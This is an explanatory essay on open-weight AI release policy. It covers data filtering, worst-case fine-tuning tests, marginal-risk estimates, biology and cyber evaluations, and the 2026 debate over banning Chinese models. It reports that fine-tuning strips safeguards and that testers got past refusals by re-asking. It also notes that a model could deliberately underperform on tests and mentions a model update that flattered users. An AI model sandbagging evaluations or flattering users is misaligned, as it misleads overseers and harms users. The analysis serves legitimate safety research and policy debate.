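Filtering training data also seems to work for removing knowledge but not for preventing bad behaviour. When other researchers removed toxic text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to push into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a filter can catch precise scientific facts because they come from a small number of documents, whereas a model doesn't need precise knowledge to be abusive or to go along with a harmful request.

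The attack's ten thousand steps were a small amount of training. They used 300 million tokens, equal to about 0.06% of the models' original training text, and took 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They have more hope that attackers will struggle to find good training material. The relatively harmless dataset and tests they used cost over $200,000 to make, and dangerous material would presumably be harder to assemble. They don't know how much that would hinder a determined attacker.

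OpenAI had much less success with filtering. It cut several biology datasets roughly in half before training gpt-oss, but the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained on the full datasets. This is likely because a model can still learn most of the same material from half of a very large dataset. Casper and colleagues conclude that the success of filtering may depend heavily on how a developer does it, and complain that developers publish too little detail for a proper comparison.

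*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) suggests that developers can improve on filtering alone. Using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects, the researchers removed medical text from the training data and also suppressed medical knowledge during training. They then measured how much medical text it took for the model to predict new medical papers as well as an unfiltered model. At 1 billion parameters, it took more than 20 times as much text as for a model trained with filtering alone.

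The approach also works outside language models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that removing viral proteins from the training data of models that learn the patterns in proteins made them worse at predicting viral proteins but not others. The effect was stronger in larger models, up to 3 billion parameters. This is encouraging because a larger model might have inferred the missing knowledge from the remaining data. The paper still describes protecting open-weight models as an unsolved problem, and the largest model tested was far smaller than Kimi K3.

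A filter that works well can also remove knowledge that legitimate users need. A hospital, for example, would want the medical knowledge that Glarou and Jaggi suppressed. In computer security, the same knowledge often helps both attackers and defenders, and Casper and colleagues regard it as an open question whether filtering can remove what helps attackers while keeping what helps defenders. If Z.AI had filtered out everything about hacking, GLM 5.2 might have been no use to Hugging Face in July 2026.

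*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) proposes that closed developers offer the public a version of a model trained on filtered data and offer trusted users the full version. An open developer could adapt this by publishing the filtered model's weights and keeping the full model behind an API. Open developers would then object, as they do to structured access, that somebody has to decide who is trusted.

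A further difficulty is that a developer has to filter the data before training the model, but can run a worst-case test only afterwards. If the test goes badly, the developer can't add the filter without paying to train the model again. Someone who builds on another company's open model never had the chance to filter its original training data.

### What would a sound test include?

There is no accepted standard for testing whether a model's safeguards survive modification. *TamperBench* (2026) argues that studies of durable safeguards use different attacks and measures of success, which makes their results hard to compare. It introduces a shared set of tests and applies it to 21 open-weight models. Until developers agree on such a set, a developer can pick a test that its safeguards happen to pass.

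The gpt-oss study and the criticisms of earlier work suggest that a sound test before an open release would include at least the following:

1. A written threshold, set before the results come in. In the framework by Tse and colleagues, a model qualifies for full open release only if the risk is acceptable for the original and for the versions that others could make from it.
2. A description of the imagined attacker, including skill, money and data. A model that is safe against a student with a laptop may not be safe against a well-funded team.
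3. Several kinds of alteration, since safeguards that withstand one often fail against another. The testers should also give the model a browser and other tools that people will connect to it.
4. Questions that measure real ability. O'Brien and colleagues found that a model could score 46% on a popular four-choice biology test by always picking the longest answer, so they removed the questions that were easy to guess.
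5. Comparison with human experts and with models that people can already get.
6. Outside testers with full access to the weights, who can run their own attacks as well as comment on the developer's.
7. New tests after any important change. OpenAI tested a nearly finished version of gpt-oss, which it considered similar to the final one.

OpenAI met most of these conditions, though its outside reviewers mainly assessed its methods. Much of the list would also apply to a closed model. The big difference is that a closed developer can reasonably test its model with the filters and account checks in place, while an open developer has to assume they have been removed.

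A full worst-case test may be too expensive for a small developer. A non-profit with twelve employees might need a million dollars for computing alone to imitate the attacker in the gpt-oss study. Tse and colleagues would allow a simpler evaluation for models well below the frontier. That seems fair, provided someone checks how capable the model is.

Worst-case testing also fits badly with how some open projects work. The tester creates a dangerous model and then has to keep it from leaking. OpenAI didn't release its altered copies of gpt-oss and described its methods only in general terms. A volunteer collective that normally does everything in public would need a private team, a secure place for the altered weights and a reason for outsiders to trust results they can't repeat.

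### Better tools, other models and more computing

Even an excellent test measures only what a developer could get the model to do at the time. The weights stay the same after release, but the tools and techniques for using them improve, so people may later get the model to do things the test didn't show.

Better tools may matter most. Wallace and colleagues admit that they gave gpt-oss fairly simple ones, and that other researchers have got better results from models by using software that tracks progress and divides a job among several agents. Such software could help with many of the model's failures in the hacking tests. If someone writes a much better version in 2027, it will work with a model from 2025.

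An attacker can also combine models, using one to plan a job and another to carry it out when neither could do both. The developer can test its model with some existing models, but not with ones that don't exist yet. This problem is worse for filtered models. *Deep Ignorance* found that they can still use dangerous information when it is included in the prompt, so a newer model could supply the knowledge that the filter kept out.

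More computing power lets an attacker try more often. If a model has a probability *p* of solving a problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has about an 11% chance of solving it within 12 attempts and about a 97% chance within 367. But some real problems are nearly always too hard and others nearly always easy, so Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to their results. They estimated that the altered gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level set. They thought this might be practical for a rich attacker searching publicly available code for flaws, but would deter one who had to avoid notice on a live system. More people will be able to afford that many attempts as computing gets cheaper.

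Extra attempts don't always help. When Wallace and colleagues had the altered model answer each biology question many times and took the most common answer, its scores didn't improve. A developer can test methods like this before release and extrapolate from the results, as they did, but can't rule out gains from methods that nobody has invented yet.

A model that can detect a test is less of a problem when the tester has trained it to do its best than it is in a refusal test. The model could still mislead the tester by deliberately underperforming.

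### A cleared release and a permanent mistake

People who object to conditions that would rule out open weights can point to the gpt-oss release. OpenAI had a threshold, tried hard to push its own model over it, failed, and published the weights. A blanket ban on open weights would have blocked that release whatever the tests found. The case also shows that an open developer could keep a commitment to withhold dangerous models while still publishing others.

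Clearing one model for release doesn't show that small developers could afford to keep a commitment to test. It also provides little evidence about the next model, especially a stronger one from a developer that reports no worst-case tests.

Supporters of conditions can reply that if OpenAI was wrong about gpt-oss, it can't correct the mistake. Casper and colleagues contrast the release with an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a closed model. When outsiders found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It couldn't do that with the larger gpt-oss model, which people were downloading from Hugging Face over 3 million times a month by the time Casper and colleagues wrote. The framework by Tse and colleagues has a "red zone" for models that nobody should release, but if a developer discovers only after release that its model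 belongs there, society has to deal with the consequences.

This is a strong argument for a margin of safety, but the size of the margin should depend on how severe the harm could be. A small chance of error is a good reason to hold back a model that might help someone start a pandemic, but a poor reason to hold back one whose likely harm is more spam.

Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, accepts that open models have no "kill switch" but still thinks an American ban on them would be a big mistake, because other countries would go on using Chinese models. He wants the US government to promise large payments to American developers whose open models meet set criteria for performance and safety. Casper and colleagues say private companies currently have limited incentives to develop durable safeguards. Payment might therefore help, but the government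 would first need a safety test that developers couldn't easily game.

Developers can also reduce the chance of a permanent mistake by releasing a model in stages. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3 in August 2026 because it was worried about dual-use risks. Selected security partners tested the model first. Z.AI then gave wider access through an API, and published the weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations.

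An ordinary API trial shows how people use a model but not how they would modify it. Casper and colleagues discuss a test closer to open release, in which the developer lets customers fine-tune the model on its servers, with few limits on the training data, and watches what they do. The developer could then see real modifications while it could still decide not to release the weights, although anyone planning serious harm would probably wait for the release.

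## How much risk does an open release add?

Open developers and their allies object that release commitments restrict open models without evidence that publishing the weights makes any harm worse. A worst-case test can show what an attacker could do with a model, but not how much the attacker could have done without it. If a scammer can already get the same email from a closed chatbot, withholding an open model does not protect the scammer's targets.

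Kapoor and colleagues turned this objection into a method in 2024. They asked researchers to estimate marginal risk, which is the harm that an open release adds beyond what closed models and older tools already make possible. Their framework has six steps. For a criminal who uses an open model to write scam emails to particular people, a researcher would:

1. Describe the threat, including who the scammers are and what resources they have.
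2. Find out how much of this fraud happens without open models.
3. List the existing defences, such as spam filters and laws against fraud.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm despite those defences. A good filter may catch a scam email whether a person or a model wrote it.
5. Consider how easily people could build new defences, perhaps with open models.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, for example about how fast models will improve.

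They then checked seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from disinformation to biological weapons, and found that six had not completed every step. One of the six was the discussion of cyberattacks by Seger and colleagues. Kapoor and colleagues added that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, but it doesn't show on its own that open models add to the risk. For instance, a study might establish that an open model gives accurate information about a dangerous virus without checking whether the same information is on Wikipedia.

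This finding supports open release less than it seems to, because the same gaps also prevent anyone from saying that the added risk is small. Researchers have been slow to fill these gaps. Tse and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools and closed models.

The framework also covers only part of the decision to release a model. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't weigh the added risk against the benefits of releasing the model or the drawbacks of withholding it, and that it can't account for dangers nobody has foreseen.

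### Added to what?

Suppose criminals attempt some harm 1,000 times a year. If they have only web search, 10 attempts succeed, and if they also have closed models, 12 succeed. Then a developer releases an open model, and 15 succeed. The open model could have this effect even if it were less capable than the closed ones, because users can remove its refusals and nobody monitors its use for abuse.

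The marginal risk of the release depends on the baseline:

15 − 10 = 5 extra successes, compared with web search

15 − 12 = 3 extra successes, compared with closed models

The second figure better measures what this release changes, as long as closed models stay as they are. But if the companies behind closed models improve their filters until those models no longer help criminals, the baseline falls back to 10 and the open model accounts for all five extra successes. Kapoor and colleagues warn against the opposite mistake of assuming that closed models are safe without checking how well their safeguards work.

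Both calculations assume the number of attempts stays at 1,000, which may be wrong too. If the open model makes the crime so easy that people try it twice as often, a 1.5% success rate over 2,000 attempts would produce 30 successes, 18 more than with closed models alone. The calculations also leave out severity, so three extra scams count the same as three extra pandemics.

### Ten small additions

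The main criticism of marginal risk is that small increases add up when developers judge each release this way. Suppose the total starts at 12 successes and ten open models come out one after another, each adding three. Each developer can truthfully say that its model adds only three, but together the ten releases raise the total to 42. Later releases even look safer than earlier ones, because adding three successes is a 25% increase when the total is 12 but less than 8% when it is 39.

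*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this a "slippery slope" and argues that a developer shouldn't justify an open release by comparing it with the developer's previous one. An open model that turns out to be dangerous stays in the baseline for good, because its developer can't withdraw it as it could a closed model. An earlier edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares the problem to a frog that fails to notice its water slowly coming to the boil.

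The gpt-oss tests show how this could happen without bad faith. Rival open models released during testing made gpt-oss look like a smaller advance. The leading open models of the time performed comparably on biology, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), so each developer could have pointed to the others when it released its own model.

Those who favor measuring marginal risk can reasonably reply that ten releases add 30 successes only if each model is more useful to criminals than everything already available. If all ten were equally useful, the first would add three and the other nine would add nothing. Since nobody can withdraw the earlier models, the latest total is also the right baseline for predicting the effect of the next release.

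Existing models are the wrong baseline for deciding how much harm to accept overall. A government could instead fix a limit on the total in advance. Suppose the limit were 20 successful attacks a year, and three releases in turn raised the total to 15, 18 and 21. The first two would pass and the third would fail. The third developer would complain that its model adds no more harm than the first one did. That complaint is fair, but it applies to any shared limit, such as a fishing quota that runs out before the last boat applies. A more serious weakness is that the limit would achieve little if a developer in another country published a similar model anyway.

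Better defences can also lower the total. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that they could keep the added risk low even as models improve. If better spam filters stopped a third of the 42 successful attempts, 28 would remain. A sensible limit would therefore apply to the harm that gets past current defences, which a government would have to keep measuring.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

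The best evidence on biological weapons comes from a trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that stood in for the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

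The models made no clear difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, but the difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource.

The trial found some signs of a modest benefit. The AI group got further through nearly all the intermediate steps. In an analysis they had not planned before the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely.

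So few people completed the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial expecting about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete them. At the completion rate they saw, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The trial by Hong and colleagues tested whether AI helps novices. It didn't test whether publishing weights adds to the danger, because all the models were closed. In terms of the invented example, the trial measured the step from 10 to 12 but not the step from 12 to 15. To measure the effect of openness, researchers would need to compare one group using an open model whose refusals had been removed with another using a closed model whose safeguards were all switched on.

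The results are still relevant to open release because Hong and colleagues used the models without safety classifiers, which is closer to what someone would get from a downloaded model. If an open model in mid-2025 had been as capable as these closed ones, it would probably have given novices similarly modest help.

That offers little reassurance in late 2026, when the best open models match closed models about a year newer than any in the trial, at least on general tests. Hong and colleagues also caution against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

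### Hacking

The evidence on hacking is more recent and more worrying, though it comes from tests of models rather than counts of crimes. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which assessed two leading open models, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. They performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI had found a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

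AISI tested GLM-5.2 in two ways. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, it matched closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company's network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got about as far as a closed model from nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats the simulations as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

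The models' safeguards barely hindered AISI. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again. A full attempt at the simulated attack cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the closed models, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

Later that month, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 before its weights were released. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven out of ten.

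The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, which ordinary customers can't do. A criminal might therefore get more help from Kimi K3 than from a stronger closed model that refuses or reports the request. The simulated network was also an easy target because the models started with access to it, nobody was defending it, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty.

These results cast some doubt on the marginal-risk framework's assumption that better models wouldn't dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. Kapoor and colleagues made that assumption in 2024 when they judged that open models added little risk from the automated search for software flaws. Their other reasons were that attackers already had tools for this, nobody had shown that criminals were using open models successfully, and defenders had better access to the systems they protected. By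 October 2026, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) had shown in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that an open model could turn published security fixes into working attacks before users received the update.

A finding that open models can attack weak systems doesn't measure how many extra attacks succeed because of them. To estimate that, investigators would need to know which model an attacker used and whether a closed model would have helped if the open one hadn't existed.

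### Sexual images

Open developers' objection is weakest for sexual images of people made without their consent, where even Kapoor and colleagues accept that open release adds considerable risk. People had long made such images with Photoshop, and by 2020 someone had used a Telegram bot to make more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. But open image models made it easier, because once someone had fine-tuned a model to depict a particular person and shared it, people with no skill could use it to make more images. Closed developers can at least block requests for them.

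According to Kapoor and colleagues, people had used open models to make "vast amounts" of this material by early 2024. They cite several incidents with identifiable victims but don't give a total, so the size of the increase is uncertain. They also warn that AI-generated images of child sexual abuse may overwhelm the police who investigate them.

The way governments choose which models to regulate doesn't fit well with the evidence of added harm. Because of fears about weapons and cyberattacks, they use thresholds of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ training operations to single out the largest models. But the evidence of added harm is clearest for image models, and one that runs on a phone is far below either threshold.

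### What does the lag mean?

If open models trail closed ones, the length of the lag affects how much risk an open release adds. Estimates of the lag vary because people measure different things. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted back from the release of each open model's weights to the first closed model on the market that had scored as well on a general index. Epoch AI, a research organisation, uses its own index and keeps a running list of its findings in *Open-weight models*. It also published an estimate for hacking by Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in five areas, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. Mozilla compared models by the length of the tasks they can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just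 4 months behind*.

| Source, 2026 | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, in The Decoder (May) | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five areas | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI (May) | Best open models since January, general ability | 4 months on average |
| AISI (July) | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware (September) | Length of task | About 4.4 months |
| Lee and Barry (October) | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
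| Raschka (December) | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability | 64 days at release |

Some of these organisations have an interest in the answer. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and The Decoder suggests that CAISI, a US government body, probably has political aims of its own. The size of the gap also depends on the test. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models*, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost half compared with private ones. But the private figures may exaggerate it, because testers sometimes run open models through outside hosts, where they perform below their best.

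The lag also changes from day to day. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and by 3 December it was 93 days behind because no better open model had replaced it. Raschka adds that closed companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they hadn't released.

AISI sees the lag as time to prepare. Companies that defend computer networks can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses in those networks before similar abilities become available without safeguards. Whether four to seven months is enough depends on how quickly each defender can patch its systems.

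The same lag limits what a closed company achieves by restricting a dangerous ability. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the biggest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. If open models followed four to seven months later, they would match these two between August and November. AISI cautions that its results don't predict this, and Kimi K3 was still well short of that level in July. But a closed company can't assume that an ability it restricts will stay unavailable for years unless open developers restrict it too.

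The risk from open releases can grow even if open models stay the same distance behind the leading models. In 2023, the leading models could do little serious hacking, and an open model six months behind them could do no more. An open model with the same lag now may be able to break into a small company's network.

How soon an attacker benefits also depends on money. Mozilla's suggested setup for Kimi K3 uses at least 64 specialised chips, which a criminal gang might be able to rent but a lone amateur usually couldn't afford. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home graphics card catch up with the best AI within a year. For someone who wants to work entirely in private, that lag of up to a year may matter more than the widely reported four months.

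### Who should have to prove what?

Kapoor and colleagues place most of the burden of proof on people who want restrictions. They say governments should impose heavy duties on open developers only with sufficient justification, and should consider further measures once research has shown a significant marginal risk. Seger and colleagues place more of the burden on the developer of a highly capable model, who they say should assess how others could misuse or modify it and consider whether people could get the same benefits more safely.

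The biology trial by Hong and colleagues, the largest study of its kind, neither showed that AI helped novices finish the work nor ruled out that it doubled their success rate. This evidence is not enough to prove that the models are safe or that they are dangerous, so their release would depend on whether developers had to prove safety or governments had to prove danger.

Nobody can undo an open release, which is a good argument for waiting when the evidence is unclear. A developer that waits six months can still publish, and by then it may know more. Seger and colleagues expect that some models will be too risky to publish at first but may become safe as defences improve. Delay has drawbacks, however, so the argument works only if someone uses the time to run tests or strengthen defences.

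A ban can have considerable drawbacks. Hedlin opposes an American ban because other countries would go on using Chinese models. He also points out that open models are often cheaper than closed ones, and he thinks China would be more likely to agree to shared safety rules if both countries had advanced open models covered by those rules.

In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published on Astral Codex Ten in August 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander argues for waiting before restricting open models. He writes that governments dislike preparing for disasters but react quickly once one begins. He expects AI to make attacks slightly worse before it makes them much worse, so a costly hack or a small poisoning would prompt a ban before anything catastrophic happened. He would rather campaigners saved their influence for dangers that would come without such warning, such as an AI system seizing power.

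This is plausible for hacking, which is so common that it would probably give an early warning. It is much less convincing for biological weapons. Alexander concedes that such attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that perhaps nobody would attempt one while AI was only slightly helpful. A ban after the first attack would also come too late for models already in circulation, including the one the attacker used.

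It would be fair to separate the duty to gather evidence from the burden of proof, which determines who loses when the evidence is unclear. The developer should do the testing, since it has the model before anyone else does. The burden of proof should depend on the severity of the harm, as the margin of safety should. It would fall on the government if the likely harm is spam, and on the developer if the likely harm is a pandemic.

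Tse and colleagues would base the evaluation of an open model on its distance from the best closed models. An open model that surpassed them would get the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring after release. One at the same level would go through standard tests, and one well below could get a simpler evaluation. The baseline again moves as closed models improve, so a model "well below" them could be more dangerous than the best model of any kind is today. For the worst harms, evaluation therefore has to depend on what a model can do, however far behind it is.

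## Do release conditions favour large closed companies?

A rule that makes developers pay for testing before they release a model may be much harder on a small open developer than on a large closed company. Critics of such rules often warn of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains influence over its regulators and uses that influence to keep competitors out. The Townhall opinion piece *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) gives the example of the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which in 40 years never approved a new airline for the main routes.

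For AI, the argument has four steps:

1. Tests, audits and reports cost about the same whatever the developer's size.
2. Large companies can easily afford them, while small ones may give up.
3. Closed companies help to write the conditions and favour ones that suit them.
4. With fewer open models, customers depend on a few suppliers, who can raise prices or cut them off.

Each step in a critic's argument needs its own evidence, because the critic could be right about the cost of an audit but wrong about who wrote the rule.

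### Who pays, and who writes the rules?

Townhall asserts that audits are fixed costs that big companies can absorb and start-ups can't, but gives no prices. Figures in TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* imply that Anthropic's sales ran at about $32 billion a year in the first half of 2026. A hypothetical $1 million set of tests would cost it about 0.003% of its annual sales, but would take a quarter of the budget of a twelve-person non-profit with $4 million. If one rule covers both, and tests really are that expensive, Anthropic could absorb the cost far more easily than the non-profit.

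But this is an advantage for large companies, whether or not they are closed. Townhall's own figures put Meta's profit last year at over $60 billion and OpenAI's expected loss this year at about $14 billion, so Meta can easily pay for audits. Closed companies have a separate advantage only when a condition, such as a duty to monitor use or a worst-case test, is harder to meet for a model that others can modify.

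Townhall would rather make companies liable for harm, because liability grows with what a product does. That would help a start-up that sells a modest closed product, but it could be worse than an audit for an open developer, because the developer would face claims over copies that strangers had altered.

There is good evidence that closed companies try to shape the rules. Anthropic has backed state AI laws and proposed a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration to screen advanced models before release, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed that the industry regulate itself through a body like the one that oversees American stockbrokers, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested giving outside evaluators desks inside AI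 companies and named METR as a suitable group. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, replied that METR was too closely tied to Anthropic's investors and staff to be independent.

None of this proves regulatory capture, because companies that know a technology well will naturally have ideas about how to regulate it. Critics would also need to show that closed companies got a rule that burdens open rivals more than safety requires. The July 2026 dispute is a useful case because both sides lobbied hard and one mostly won.

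### Kimi K3 and the threat of a ban

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July. It scored near the top of industry benchmarks at a much lower price than comparable American models. In the eleven days before the weights were published, much of Silicon Valley became convinced that the US government might stop Americans from using the model.

On 20 July, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that Kimi had revived efforts to restrict foreign open models. The year before, officials had considered four measures:

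- putting Chinese AI companies on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, which would in effect have cut off American access without a licence;
- issuing an official warning about the companies, to discourage American firms from using their models;
- letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches;
- using powers over supply chains to target the models.

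One anonymous source told Axios that every three to five months, leading AI labs or their allies brought the administration an idea for banning open-source models. Colleagues who feared stifling innovation had blocked all four, but some of those colleagues had since left. Sacks wrote on X that the leading closed labs, which he called a duopoly, wanted the government to "eliminate their open-source competition".

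The New York Times later reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals on national security grounds, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. The newspaper cited more than half a dozen current and former officials in government and industry. The Decoder also notes that the newspaper is suing OpenAI over copyright. A White House official dismissed the earlier reports of curbs as baseless speculation, according to The Standard's *Nearly 200 US startups urge Trump administration not to ban Chinese open-source*.

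The measures on that list would have restricted models because of where they came from, even if the developer had tested them thoroughly, so they were not release commitments. Such a ban would be the clearest example of a rule that helps closed American companies, but it is weak evidence about whether a testing requirement would help them too.

On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable model. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model a large number of prompts, collects the answers and trains another model to produce similar ones. The second model picks up much of the first one's ability with far less computing power than training from scratch. The developer needs only the answers, so it can distil a closed model through an ordinary customer account.

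Distillation is also a routine way to make small, cheap models. Kratsios said legitimate distillation was vital to open innovation and objected only to large-scale, covert copying, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Moonshot denied the charge. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher quoted by Just Security, thought Fable 5 probably came out too late to affect Kimi K3.

### Two letters to Washington

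On the day of Kratsios's accusation, a new group called the Little Tech Association wrote to him and to Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, on behalf of 179 start-ups (AI Central's figure; most news reports say "nearly 200"). *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI* (Constantin, 2026) names Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, and the privacy company Proton among the signatories.

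The letter's signatories argued that losing foreign open models would stifle competition, entrench the leading companies and act as a tax on intelligence. Exame's *'Imposto sobre IA'* (2026) describes the letter in most detail. The signatories said that if a platform raises its prices, a founder using an open model can change suppliers or run the model on a customer's own machines. They also cited a survey of founders linked to Y Combinator, in which almost half the companies that replied ran most of their live operations on open models. The association supplied that figure, and nobody has checked it independently.

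The start-ups left room for conditions on release, but put the burden of proof on the government. The first of their letter's five principles is that American developers should be free to publish weights unless the government shows that publication itself creates a material risk and that narrower safeguards wouldn't be enough. The start-ups also accepted stricter requirements for models controlled by foreign adversaries when federal agencies use them in government systems or critical infrastructure.

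Suhail Doshi, a founder who belongs to the association, went much further and said that a ban would immediately ruin hundreds of companies and benefit Anthropic. He was right that start-ups would have to pay more for a closed model, but he gave no count to support his claim that hundreds would fail. Some companies could presumably have switched to an American or European open model, though Axios described the American alternatives as limited.

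The industry letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, followed on 24 July. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, shared it in his first post on X. Its signatories claim that open models help people defend against cyberattacks. They also argue that open weights create competition "not only among model developers" but also among sellers of cloud computing, chips and applications. A hospital or factory can use a cheap specialised model for routine work and pay for a leading one only when it needs to. A customer that can run a model anywhere is also less likely to be locked into one supplier.

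The letter launched with 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face, Mistral and Mozilla, but not OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) counted 32 by 25 July, including OpenAI, and Google joined the same weekend. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) gave the total as 235 on 2 August. By 3 August it had passed 270, and Microsoft, which was collecting the names, later stopped adding more. Anthropic was the only leading American AI lab that didn't sign.

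The letter's more than 270 signatures suggest that companies widely use open models or hope to sell services around them, but they are weaker evidence about release conditions, because the letter is vague on that subject. Its signatories oppose "premature restrictions", which doesn't rule out later ones, and they praise rigorous evaluation and red-teaming. They never claim that a testing requirement would be too expensive for small developers.

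Shepard (2026) notes in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that the letter doesn't mention China either. OpenAI could therefore sign it and still want action against Moonshot.

The open side got most of what it wanted and Anthropic and OpenAI got very little, which suggests that the two companies had not captured Washington. After the outcry, the administration turned to making American models more competitive, according to The Decoder. The administration's AI framework of early August explicitly left open models unrestricted once their developers had released them (Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026)). *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reported that by mid-October the government still hadn't put Chinese open-model companies on the Entity List over distillation.

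### Would customers depend on a few suppliers?

Some market data support the signatories on competition. Vercel, a platform for software developers, routes requests to many models. Open models processed more than half of the text it handled in August 2026, up from 13% in April, according to TechCentral.ie. Customers evidently switch quickly when a good, cheap model appears.

Anthropic nevertheless took nearly two-thirds of the spending on the same platform. Since it processed less than half the text, its customers must have paid nearly twice as much per unit of text as users of open models, and probably a good deal more. Many people seem to think a closed model is worth the higher price for some jobs. Losing open models would most hurt customers with large amounts of routine work.

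Prices have fallen too. The investment research company Morningstar estimates that the cost of processing a fixed amount of text at a fixed level of quality fell by 97% between the end of 2024 and autumn 2026, from $17 to 50 cents. Open models probably deserve some of the credit, but so do better chips and competition between the closed companies, none of which has had the best model for long. These figures suggest what customers could lose if open models became scarce, but they don't measure the effect of any particular release condition, including how many developers it would drive out.

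Open weights still leave some customers dependent on the supplier. Under Kimi K3's licence, a company that sells access to models and has more than $20 million in annual revenue must make a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially (Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*). A big American host therefore needs Moonshot's consent, though a start-up can run the model itself.

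Future versions are even less certain. In October China proposed export controls on advanced models, including those with at least two trillion parameters, according to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026). Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. If China stopped Moonshot from publishing its successor, existing users would keep their copies, but those would quickly become outdated. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, so customers care about having a recent model.

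### Amodei's alternative

Amodei replied to the industry letter on 27 July in a post for Anthropic. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and argued that a ban on Chinese ones wouldn't address his fears. He was most worried that an authoritarian government would build stronger AI than America's and use it for military domination or repression, which it could do with a secret model that no American business ever used. He also feared cyberattacks and biological attacks, but the attackers were unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, so barring those businesses from using Chinese models wouldn't stop them.

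He proposed three measures instead:

1. Stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and crack down on smuggling.
2. Act against industrial-scale distillation.
3. Require safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and exempt less capable ones entirely.

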